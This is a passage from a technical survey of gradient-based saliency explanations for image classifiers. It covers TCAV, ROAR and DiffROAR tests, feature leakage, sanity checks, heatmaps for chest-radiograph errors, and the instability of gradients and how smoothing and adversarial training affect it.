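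TCAV counts the signs of these derivatives because their scale is not known in advance, as *Best of both worlds* (2021) explains. Counting signs prevents a few large derivatives from dominating the score, but a negligible effect can score 1 if it is consistently positive, and a strong effect that changes direction can score 0.5. For the classifier z, if the layer is the features themselves and the concept direction is x1, the score over the positive class is 0.5, even though x1 has a larger effect than x2 on every sample in that class.

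Almost any set of images yields some vector, so TCAV repeats the procedure with different contrast images and uses a t-test to compare the scores with those of random vectors. This guards against directions that arise by chance, but not against confounding in the concept set, such as stripes that always appear with grass. TCAV also differentiates a single logit, so adding the same function to every logit could change the scores without changing any prediction.

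### Averaging over edits of one image

A concept that matters for a class may be irrelevant to a particular image, where something else can hide or outweigh it. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2026) therefore pool derivatives over versions of one image. They change one meaningful property step by step, whereas SmoothGrad adds random noise. They might use an image-editing model to darken a dog's fur and record the classifier's output at every step. They use these values to estimate the derivative of the output with respect to the property, then average its absolute value to get the expected property gradient magnitude.

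The absolute value matters for the same reason as in z. Penzel and Denzler imagine an age classifier and a young person whose hair goes from brown to grey to white. The predicted age might rise and then fall, because some young people dye their hair white or platinum blonde, and the signed derivatives would then cancel. If the output only rises or only falls, the average is the total change divided by the length of the path, so the intermediate steps add nothing.

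Three networks were trained to distinguish cats from dogs: one on ordinary data, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. Darkening a light-furred dog changed the answers of both biased networks but not the ordinary one. Their scores were nonetheless similar, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the ordinary one. Lightening all the dark cats in the test set separated the networks more clearly, with average scores of 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the ordinary one. When a score is near 0.01, the label may or may not change, depending on how far the image was from the decision boundary.

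Penzel and Denzler also used the score to predict whether an edit would change the label. With the biased networks, its predictions were correct for 82% to 84% of images, while the best of six other methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, reached 68%. With classifiers of skin lesions, where the edit added a coloured patch that is a known source of bias, the score reached 93% to 96% and the other methods at most 80%. The comparison favours their score because it uses the classifier's outputs during the edit whose effect it predicts, while the other methods used only the change in their heatmaps between the first and last images.

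Random fluctuations also raise an average of absolute values, so Penzel and Denzler add a permutation test. They shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times and compare the original score with the scores from the shuffled outputs. The test detects whether the output changes systematically with the property but doesn't measure how much it changes. Darkening the background behind the dog had a statistically significant effect on all three networks, although one of the scores was only 0.00006.

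The results depend on the quality of the edits. An editing model asked to darken fur may also alter the animal's shape or the lighting, and the score for fur colour would then include the effects of those changes. Users can inspect the edited images, an advantage over moving activations along a concept vector, but they still have to think of the right property to test.

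## Tests of whether large derivatives mark the features that matter

People who read a saliency map or a list of gradient scores usually look first for the largest values, assuming that features with larger derivatives matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli call this assumption (A) in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021). It doesn't follow from the definition of a derivative. At (1.5, 2.5), the classifier z = x1² + x2 − 4 has a logit of 0.75 and a gradient of (3, 1). Setting x1 to 0 lowers the logit by 2.25, while setting x2 to 0 lowers it by 2.5, so the feature with the smaller derivative has the larger effect. The assumption could still be a good rule of thumb for trained networks. Researchers have tested it by deleting pixels, retraining networks, scrambling their weights and building data sets in which they know where the relevant features are.

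### Importance to the model and information about the label

A feature can matter in two ways. It matters to a model if changing it changes the model's output, and it is informative about the label if it helps to predict the true class. A model may ignore an informative feature because another feature supplies the same information. It may also rely on a feature unrelated to the label, such as the suppressor variables mentioned earlier.

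Suppose a machine measures a patient's blood sample, x1, and a blank sample, x2. The patient is ill (y = 1) or healthy (y = −1), with equal probability, and the readings are

x1 = 0.9·y + n1 and x2 = n2

The errors n1 and n2 are normal with variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8, because they come from the same machine. The best possible classifier has the logit 5·x1 − 4·x2 and is right for 93% of patients, compared with 82% for the best classifier that uses x1 alone. The blank reading, x2, predicts the illness no better than chance when used alone, but its gradient score of −4 is nearly as large in magnitude as the 5 for x1.

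*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically dependent on the label, which makes x2 unimportant. Many popular explanation methods did poorly on a benchmark of such linear problems. The paper cites 2014 work by Haufe and colleagues on how to interpret the weights of linear models in brain imaging. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for the scores that popular methods give in a two-feature problem of this kind. Many of them give the suppressor a non-zero score.

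Other methods give x2 a score of zero by accounting for the correlation between the features. One such method scores each feature by its covariance with the logit, which is 5 × 0.8 − 4 × 1 = 0 for x2 and 5.85 for x1. This calculation requires the distribution of the data as well as the classifier. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* concludes that nobody can understand even the simplest multivariate models without knowing essential properties of that distribution.

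The earlier defence of gradient scores applies here too, because (5, −4) correctly describes the model. If the blank reading drifts up by 1 while x1 stays the same, the logit falls by 4, and an engineer who maintains the system needs to know that. A doctor who wants to know which readings are signs of the illness needs a different kind of score.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* adds that changing a suppressor can alter the model's output but has no effect on the real-world target. The same is true of some features that are related to the target. In the paper's example, treating a symptom of a genetic condition may change the prediction without affecting the condition.

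The definition based on statistical dependence is also stricter than it may seem. It excludes x2, even though x2 carries information about the illness once x1 is known. That information raises accuracy from 82% to 93% when the classifier uses both features.

### Deleting the highest-scoring pixels

The simplest test replaces an image's highest-scoring pixels with a value meant to be uninformative, such as the mean colour, and runs the classifier again. If accuracy falls steeply, the scores have supposedly found the pixels that matter. Because the classifier stays the same, the test concerns the pixels' importance to that particular model.

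Deletion is a large change, however, and a derivative is guaranteed to describe only small ones. At (1.5, 2.5), the gradient's ranking would fail a deletion test even though both derivatives are correct. Deletion also produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on, which is why Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted such tests.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this unfamiliarity matters. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean value, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels was therefore enough for most of the original accuracy, and most of the fall to 0.5% occurred because the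 original network had never seen images of this kind.

### Removing pixels and retraining

To separate the two causes, Hooker and colleagues propose remove-and-retrain (ROAR):

1. Train a network and compute scores for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-scoring fraction of pixels in each image with the mean value.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the modified training images.
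4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images, and average the result over five training runs.

If the scores are good, replacing the highest-scoring pixels should remove the useful ones and leave the new network with low accuracy. Two controls don't use the network. One is a random choice of pixels, and the other is a Sobel filter, which picks out edges. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of food) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds) after replacing 90% of the pixels.

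| Pixels replaced | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random 90% | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Strongest edges | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Highest gradient scores | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Highest average squared gradients | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |

Removing the pixels with the highest gradient scores did less damage than removing pixels at random. Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better. The squared variant of SmoothGrad, with 15 noisy copies of each image (last row), did far better than random removal.

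Plain gradients did poorly partly because of their signs. Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels by signed derivative, so the 10% that remained had the most negative derivatives, which are often large in size. A saliency map that uses absolute values would have removed many of these pixels. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores first, which gives the same ranking as absolute values, plain gradients did slightly better than random removal. Signs may also explain a result for ordinary SmoothGrad on Birdsnap, where networks trained on only the tenth of the pixels with the lowest scores reached 65.02% accuracy, almost as high as with complete images. The size of a single gradient therefore gives some indication of where the information is, but a weak one.

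Because the retrained network can learn from any pixels that remain, ROAR shows whether the deleted pixels contained information about the label that is not available elsewhere in the image. If two pixels carry the same information, deleting one of them does not reduce the new network's accuracy, even if the original network relied on that pixel completely. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore remove pixels in several stages, expecting accuracy to fall suddenly once every copy of the information is gone.

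Hooker and colleagues' own artificial example shows how much the two kinds of importance can differ. It has 16 features, four of which contain the signal that determines the label. All 16 also contain some shared noise, about ten times as strong as the signal. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and deleted the features in the worst possible order, beginning with the 12 that have no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, and they treat this drop as a failure of the deletion test. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 had been deleted.

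But those 12 features are suppressors. They record the shared noise, and the linear model uses them to subtract it from the other four, so deleting them disables the model. A model retrained without them can cancel most of the noise by comparing the four remaining features with one another. The deletion test correctly measured how much the original model depends on the 12 features, and ROAR correctly measured whether the other four are enough to predict the label.

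The shape of the gaps could also cause errors. If the scores picked out the outline of a bird exactly, the image would have a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained network could learn to recognise it. A perfect set of scores could then do badly on the test. Yang and colleagues object more generally that deletion changes the distribution of inputs, while retraining changes the model being explained. Neither procedure tests the original model on the kind of image it was trained to classify.

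### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test only whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. In the first test, they replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compare the new map with the original after each step. If the map hardly changes, it can't be useful for finding faults in the network. In the second test, they shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it has memorised over 95% of them. That network has learned nothing general about the classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

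Plain gradients and Grad-CAM heatmaps passed both tests. The maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the results depended on how they compared the maps. Multiplying by the input preserves the picture even when the gradient is random, so the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the correlation between signed scores dropped to zero almost immediately.

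Adebayo and colleagues also explain how edges can appear in a map without any learning. They consider a network that slides one random 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLU units around it are on. In a uniform area, the same units are on around every pixel, so the derivative is constant. But it changes where the brightness changes, so the map looks like a drawing of the object.

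Passing these tests is a minimal requirement. A method that ranked pixels from the smallest derivative to the largest would pass as easily as the usual ranking, because both rankings change when the model's weights change. The tests don't measure how much a pixel matters to the model or how much information it carries about the label, although a map that fails them is unlikely to be a good guide to either.

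Failing these tests is less conclusive than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the results of the weight test depend on the data. The paper uses images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these tasks, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the relevant object and passed. But when an image has a single object on an empty background, any method that draws edges will highlight that object whatever the network has learned. The paper finds no reason in these tests to prefer either method.

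### Comparing the top pixels with the bottom pixels

Shah and colleagues argue that ROAR alone cannot test assumption (A), because the assumption compares features with high scores to features with low scores. Their version, DiffROAR, keeps the k% of pixels with the largest absolute gradients in every image, sets the rest to zero, and trains and tests a new network on the result. It then does the same with the k% that have the smallest absolute gradients, and takes the difference:

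DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A positive DiffROAR value supports the assumption, random scores give 0 on average, and a negative value means the pixels with small derivatives are more informative. Formally, each accuracy is the best that any network of the given architecture could achieve on the reduced images, and retraining gives an estimate of it. Like ROAR, DiffROAR measures information about the label, so conclusions about the original network depend on assuming that the retrained networks use the same features.

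Shah and colleagues used CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. They tested values of k from 5% upwards, with five runs for each. They took gradients of the predicted class's logit from both standard and robust models.

| Data set | Network | Standard model | Robust models |
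|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | two hidden layers, fully connected | positive for every k below 100% | positive, and higher by roughly 10 to 30 points at k = 10% |
| Fashion MNIST | two hidden layers, fully connected | about the same as random scores for most k | positive for every k below 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | negative for k below 40% | positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | negative for k below 40% | positive |

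The assumption holds for one standard model, has little support in another and fails in the two convolutional networks, where a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest derivatives than from those with the largest. It holds reasonably well in all the robust models, and DiffROAR is higher when the training guards against larger changes. Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern when they differentiated the loss instead of the logit, and when they varied the retraining settings.

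How poorly standard models score depends on the architecture. At k = 20%, DiffROAR was about −5 points for DenseNet-121, but 2 points for Inception v3 and 1 point for VGG11, compared with about 15 points for robust versions of all three. There is therefore stronger evidence that plain gradients are uninformative in standard convolutional networks than that they rank pixels backwards.

A negative value may also have causes other than bad scores. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so a new network can learn more from pixels scattered over the whole image than from the same number packed together. If the top pixels form clusters and the bottom pixels don't, DiffROAR will be biased towards the bottom ones. The difference between standard and robust models is harder to dismiss because it appears on every data set, but those models could also differ in how their high-scoring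 pixels are arranged.

### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Photographs don't come with a list of the pixels that determine the label, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a data set in which those pixels are known. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The other, the null block, contains a square with diagonal lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is in the top block in half of the images and in the bottom block in the rest.

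Both standard and robust networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the whole null block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged. The networks therefore don't need the block, which also contains no information about the label. Even so, the gradients of standard networks highlighted it along with the digit, in both fully connected networks and a ResNet-18, while the gradients of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

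Shah and colleagues suspected that the scores in the null block reflect other images, in which that position holds the digit. They call this feature leakage. To test the idea, they made a version of the data in which the digit is always in the top block. Standard networks trained on it had large gradients only on the digit, as expected if leakage were the cause. They also ruled out the random starting weights as the source of the null-block gradients, because gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them. Leakage occurred with other pairs of digits and with all ten. It also affected SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and a method that covers parts of the image in turn.

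Networks trained with the digit always in the top block were only about 55% accurate when the digit was in the bottom block, so they had evidently learned which block to use, even though a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere.

A simplified data set makes the cause visible. Each sample has ten features. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class, and every other feature is 0. The last five are always 0. One classifier that labels every sample correctly has the logit

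x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5

For the positive sample whose third feature is 1, the gradient is 1 for each of the first five features and 0 for the last five. Four of the five features with large scores are 0 in this sample, and deleting them would have no effect. Their scores are large because these features hold the signal in other samples, where the classifier has to respond to it. The gradient at one sample therefore reflects what the classifier has learned from the whole data set, and it will mislead a reader who takes it as a description of that sample.

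Shah and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that leakage can result from ordinary training. It allows d blocks of features instead of single features, and noise of size less than 1/(10d). The network is infinitely wide, with one hidden layer of ReLU units. An earlier result by Chizat and Bach implies that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, one that makes the smallest margin on the data as large as possible for weights of a fixed total size. The theorem proves that, for some max-margin classifier, the gradient of the loss at every sample has the same non-zero length on each of the d/2 blocks that can hold the signal and is 0 on the rest.

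Without noise, the classifier in the proof has a logit proportional to the sum above, as long as that sum is between −1 and 1. The theorem shows that such a classifier exists but not that training must find it, and real networks have finite width. In an experiment, a network with 10,000 hidden units, trained in the ordinary way, did put equal weight on all five features.

A ReLU network doesn't have to leak. For the same data, Shah and colleagues consider a classifier whose logit is proportional to

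max(0, 3·x_i − 1) − max(0, −3·x_i − 1), summed over the first five features

This classifier gives every sample the same label as before. A feature with the value 0 leaves both of its units switched off, so its derivative is 0 and only the feature with the signal gets a nonzero score. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to this classifier when it guards against changes of nearly 0.5 in each feature. They couldn't prove it, but a robust network in their experiment did single out the feature with the signal.

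A leaked gradient correctly measures sensitivity. In the sum classifier, raising x1 slightly raises the logit by the same amount, even if the signal is in x3. Shah and colleagues accept that this is natural in hindsight, but object to using such scores to show which parts of an image led to the prediction. Leakage is stronger evidence against assumption (A) than suppressors are, because a suppressor does contribute to the model's output. But leakage doesn't fully explain the results for photographs. Spreading large scores over irrelevant places should bring DiffROAR closer to 0, but it is not obvious why this would make DiffROAR negative.

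### Can heatmaps reveal a classifier's errors?

If a classifier reports a disease but the heatmap highlights the wrong part of the image, a doctor might conclude that the report is mistaken. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether heatmaps can reveal errors in this way. They used Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP rather than plain gradients, but Grad-CAM is based on derivatives, and they estimated the SHAP values with a method that averages gradients.

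Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They evaluated each network on 25,554 radiographs from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each combination of a radiograph and a possible finding, such as an enlarged heart, counted as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false, depending on the network and the hospital, so there were many errors to detect.

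They summarised each heatmap by its enrichment:

enrichment = share of the heatmap inside the chest region / share of the image that the region covers

A heatmap spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. If misplaced heatmaps indicated errors, false findings would have lower enrichment than true ones. The table gives the probability that a random true finding scores higher than a random false one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Confidence is how far the network's logit was above its threshold for reporting the finding. The last column shows how much this probability changed when Chapagai and colleagues added enrichment to an error detector based on confidence and the agreement between predictions for the radiograph and its mirror image.

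| DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM enrichment | Confidence | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Enrichment was informative only in Hanoi, and there it made the combined detector worse. At the NIH, where Chapagai and colleagues had calibrated the detector, false findings had slightly more concentrated heatmaps than true ones after adjusting for confidence, so calibration made the detector count a concentrated heatmap as evidence of a false finding. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed. Recalibrating the detector with labelled cases from each hospital did not clearly improve its detection of false findings either.

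The transformer's results were no more encouraging. Its Grad-CAM enrichment was between 0.522 and 0.536 at the three sites, and adding it to the detector changed the result by less than 0.005. The Grad-CAM heatmaps were often almost uniform and agreed poorly with LIME and SHAP, but enrichment computed from LIME and SHAP was also close to chance. For the detector calibrated at the NIH, the confidence intervals exclude an improvement of more than 0.011 with either network at any of the three sites.

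Grad-CAM had passed the weight-randomisation test for both networks. Its heatmaps depended on what the networks had learned, but they still didn't help to detect errors. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a confident false finding, like a true one, rests on strong apparent evidence in the chest. For the DenseNet, the heatmap isn't a separate source of evidence from the logit, because before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the map's values add up to the number of places in the map times the difference between the logit and a constant.

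Enrichment is a crude summary because it only measures whether a heatmap falls on the chest. It would not reveal that a network had relied on the wrong lung, or on a tube inserted to treat the disease. The heatmaps also did badly in a more direct comparison with radiologists. On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the DenseNet's heatmap fell inside the area outlined by radiologists 57.5% of the time, and the transformer's 38.1%, compared with 88.8% for points marked by other radiologists. The labels are another weakness, because those from the NIH came from automated reading of reports, and some of the supposedly false findings there were probably real. The study shows that a heatmap in a plausible place is poor evidence that the finding is correct. Chapagai and colleagues did not ask doctors to use the heatmaps, so it doesn't show whether an experienced reader could learn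 more from them than a single number captures.

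## How stable derivatives are and how training changes them

A heatmap is less useful to a doctor if it differs between two nearly identical radiographs. Gradient scores can differ between such images even when the label stays the same and the logits hardly change, because a function's slope can change completely while its value barely changes. How easily this happens depends on the network's architecture and training.

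### Why nearby inputs can have different gradients

A ReLU network that returns the larger of two positive features outputs 3 at both (3, 2.99) and (2.99, 3). These inputs are only 0.014 apart but lie in different linear pieces, so the gradient is (1, 0) at the first and (0, 1) at the second. Integrated Gradients scores with a baseline of (0, 0) also jump, from (3, 0) to (0, 3), because the line from the baseline to each input stays in that input's linear piece.

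In a smooth network the gradient can't jump. For a small step d it changes by about

∇f(x + d) − ∇f(x) ≈ H·d

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. In the classifier z = x1² + x2 − 4, raising x1 by 0.1 always raises the score of x1 by 0.2. That is 5% of its score at C and 10% at B, while at A it turns a score of 0 into 0.2.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, use this approximation to argue that gradients are less stable when there are many features. For a single unit f = g(w · x), the gradient is g'(w · x)·w. Under the approximation, a step d changes every partial derivative by the same proportion, (w · d)·g''/g'. If d moves each feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w · d equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal and w has Euclidean length 1, this sum is about 1.4 with two features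 and about 224 with 50,000 pixels, so tiny changes to many features can add up to a large change in the gradient.

The argument accounts for changes in the length of a gradient, but not for changes in which pixels a saliency map highlights. With a single unit, every pixel's score changes by the same factor, so the ranking of the pixels stays the same. The ranking can change only if the network has at least two hidden units with different weights, whose slopes change by different amounts.

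Bhusal and colleagues derive a bound for the same one-unit model. The gradient changes by |g'(s') − g'(s)|·|w| between x and x', where s = w · x and s' = w · x'. By the mean value theorem, |g'(s') − g'(s)| is at most the largest value of |g''| times |s' − s|, and |s' − s| is at most |w|·|x' − x|. The gradient therefore changes by at most max|g''|·|w|²·|x' − x|. This bound has the same limitation, but it correctly reflects that sharply bending activation functions and large weights are sources of instability.

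### Shattered gradients in deep networks

The number of linear pieces in a ReLU network can grow exponentially with depth. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how this affects gradients before training. They built networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer, gave them random weights, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

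With one hidden layer, the derivative behaved like a random walk as the input changed, and neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. This is because the derivative is a sum of the weights of the units that are on, and a small change in the input switches only a few of them. With 24 layers, the derivatives looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

The explanation comes from counting the paths over which the chain rule sums, which in a ReLU network are the paths through units that are on. When the weights are random and independent, only the paths that are on for both inputs make their derivatives correlate. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input switches on half of the units in a layer and that a quarter are on for both inputs. Each layer then halves the proportion of shared paths, so over L layers the correlation is

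1/2^L

This is about 0.001 for 10 layers. Residual networks lose correlation more slowly because their skip connections add a layer's input to its output, providing paths that are always on. In the basic version, the correlation is (3/4)^L. It falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/(β√L), if the network also uses batch normalisation (which rescales each unit's values over a batch of samples) and multiplies each layer's contribution by a factor β. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. Without skip connections, it is indistinguishable from zero.

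The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks on batches of 256 CIFAR-10 images. With two layers, the gradients of different images had a visible correlation structure whether or not the network had skip connections. At 50 layers, this structure was still visible only in the network with skip connections.

These results are only indirect evidence about saliency maps. They apply to networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. The formulas also leave out very close neighbours, since two inputs that switch on the same units have the same gradient at any network depth.

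### How far explanations move while predictions hold

Ghorbani and colleagues measured instability in SqueezeNet, a small trained image network. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 brightness levels out of 256. For plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, on average fewer than 300 of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Two unrelated maps of about 50,000 pixels would share only about 20 of their top 1,000, so the maps kept some of their information. Their overall shape also changed little.

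Deliberately chosen changes of the same maximum size had a much larger effect and could move the bright area off the object entirely. The labels stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb. Explanations were more stable on CIFAR-10, whose images have far fewer pixels, which fits the argument about the number of features.

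Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that someone can alter an image to give it an explanation of their choice. They tested six methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, on 100 images each with the network VGG-16. Barely visible changes to an image made its explanation closely resemble that of an unrelated image. The network's label for each image stayed the same, and the median change in its output was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

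A stable prediction is therefore not evidence that its explanation is stable. If an image comes from someone with an interest in the outcome, the user also can't assume that a convincing saliency map reflects how the network treats unaltered images.

### The curvature bound

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the instability of plain gradients to the shape of the network's contours, the sets of inputs that give the same output. The contours of z are parabolas, and the decision boundary is the contour where z = 0. The gradient is at right angles to the contour, so if the gradient changes direction while the output stays the same, the contour must bend.

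Let n(x) be the gradient divided by its length, which keeps the direction and the ranking of the features. The bound on its change takes three steps:

1. Along a contour, n turns at a rate of at most λ, the contour's largest curvature in the area. Over a path of length s, it therefore changes by at most λ·s.
2. In a direction u of length 1 along the contour, the curvature is |uᵀHu| divided by the length of the gradient. If the gradient has a minimum length in the area, a limit on H also limits λ.
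3. Suppose the network uses softplus, (1/β)·log(1 + exp(βs)), a smooth substitute for ReLU that approaches it as β grows. The second derivative of softplus is at most β/4. Each term of H contains one such second derivative, so H is at most proportional to β.

Together these steps give

|n(x') − n(x)| ≤ λ·s ≤ β·C·s

where the constant C depends on the network's weights.

The second step explains why the gradient's direction can be unstable at one point and stable at another even if H is the same everywhere. For z, the gradient has length 1 at A and the contour's curvature there is 2, while at C the gradient has length 4.12 and the curvature is 0.03. Moving 0.1 along the contour turns the gradient by about 11 degrees at A and by less than 0.2 degrees at C.

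The bound is an upper limit, so a large value allows for instability but doesn't prove it. The distance s is measured along the contour, which can wind, so two inputs that are close in a straight line can be far apart along it. ReLU itself has no finite bound, because β would have to be infinite and the contours have corners.

In a softplus version of the network that returns the larger of two features, β affects how much the gradient changes between the points (3, 2.99) and (2.99, 3). With β = 100, the gradient changes from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.27, 0.73), so the features still swap ranks. With β = 1, it changes only from about (0.50, 0.45) to about (0.50, 0.46).

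### Is the method or the model at fault?

When a change to an image alters its saliency map, Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference to the network rather than to a flaw in saliency maps. Each map correctly measures sensitivity at its own input.

In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka and colleagues argue that an explanation's scores should be robust only when the model is. They reason that a faithful explanation should describe what the model does and not what the user expects, so it ought to reflect abrupt changes in the model.

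The argument about discrete data, discussed earlier, can't fully explain the instability, because the softplus network with β = 100 has continuous features and its scores still swap places. It is also unclear what Potyka and colleagues mean by a robust model. If stable predictions are enough, the networks in these experiments were robust to the changes tested, so their explanations should have been stable too. If the gradient must also be stable, the requirement that robust models have stable explanations holds automatically for gradient scores and can't be used to judge them.

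The opposing argument is based on what users need. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a clinician who uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy. Suppose two scans look the same and the classifier calls both malignant, but the maps highlight different places. Even if each map is correct for its own scan, the clinician still doesn't know where to take the biopsy. The scans may differ only by scanner noise, which is irrelevant to the patient.

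This objection is about the question being asked, and it applies even to a user who cares only about sensitivity. If the features can be measured only to within 0.01, a reading of (3, 2.99) doesn't determine whether the gradient is (1, 0) or (0, 1), so reporting either one alone overstates the precision. Instability also limits how far from the sample a correct gradient is useful, because the faster a score can change, the shorter its validity radius. A user interested in changes of practical size needs a range of scores, or an average such as SmoothGrad, over inputs that are equivalent for the user's purpose.

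### Smoother activations and penalties on the gradient

Dombrowski and colleagues address this by smoothing only the explanation. The original ReLU network still makes the prediction, but they compute the gradient on a copy that has the same weights and uses softplus units with β around 1. On altered images, lowering β restored the original explanation. The smoothed explanations were also substantially harder to alter when the changes were designed with smoothing in mind.

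Softplus smoothing is closely related to SmoothGrad. For a network with one ReLU unit, averaging the gradient over noise from a certain bell-shaped distribution gives exactly the gradient of the softplus version. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, though the two methods' maps look similar in practice. Softplus smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad usually needs 10 to 50 of each.

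Smoothing the classifier's own activations also changes its predictions. *Curvature Tuning* (2025) describes a family of activation functions that ranges from a network's original ones to straight lines. With straight-line activations, the whole network is linear, so its Hessian is zero and its gradient is the same at every input. But its decision boundary is then flat and can't reproduce the parabola of z, so beyond some point, making the gradient more stable makes the classifier less accurate.

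Another option is to penalise the length of the input gradient during training. Ross and Doshi-Velez showed that this makes networks more robust and easier to interpret, according to the review of earlier work in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026). In Srinivas and Fleuret's experiment, such a penalty lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points.

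A shorter gradient is not necessarily more stable in direction. Dividing a logit by 20 makes its gradient and Hessian 20 times smaller, but the gradient's direction changes as fast as before when the input moves. A curvature penalty targets instability more directly by penalising the difference between the gradient at a training sample and the gradient a short step away.

Adversarial training seems to reduce curvature without an explicit penalty. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) presents new evidence that adversarial training makes decision boundaries closer to linear, and finds that networks with more curved boundaries tend to be more vulnerable to adversarial examples. This fits the earlier findings that robust models have gradients closer to the normals of their boundaries and do better on DiffROAR.

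### Why adversarial training gives sparse maps

Robust models also tend to have sparse saliency maps, in which a few pixels have large scores and most have scores near zero. A linear approximation suggests why. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the worst change raises the training loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, so training against such changes is similar to penalising that sum.

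Penalising the sum of the absolute derivatives favours using few features. Suppose x1 differs by 2 between two classes, x2 differs by 1, and the logit must differ by 1. The logits 0.5·x1 and 0.4·x1 + 0.2·x2 both achieve this. The first has the smaller sum of absolute derivatives, 0.5 against 0.6, so the penalty favours it, although it does not use x2. A penalty on the gradient's Euclidean length would favour the second, whose gradient has length 0.45 instead of 0.5.

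Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this argument for nonlinear networks. They consider two classes and ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and minimise the sum of three terms:

- the average training loss
- ε times a penalty on how far the output can move in the wrong direction, per unit of ε, when each sample changes by up to ε
- λ times the usual penalty on squared weights (weight decay)

The theorem lets the numbers of samples and hidden units grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero in a fixed proportion, slowly enough for the random errors from finite data and finite width to disappear. For n samples, one suitable choice is n hidden units with ε and λ both equal to n^(−1/3). Some sequence of the trained networks then converges to a classifier that has the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it has the smallest value of

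average sum of absolute derivatives + α × complexity

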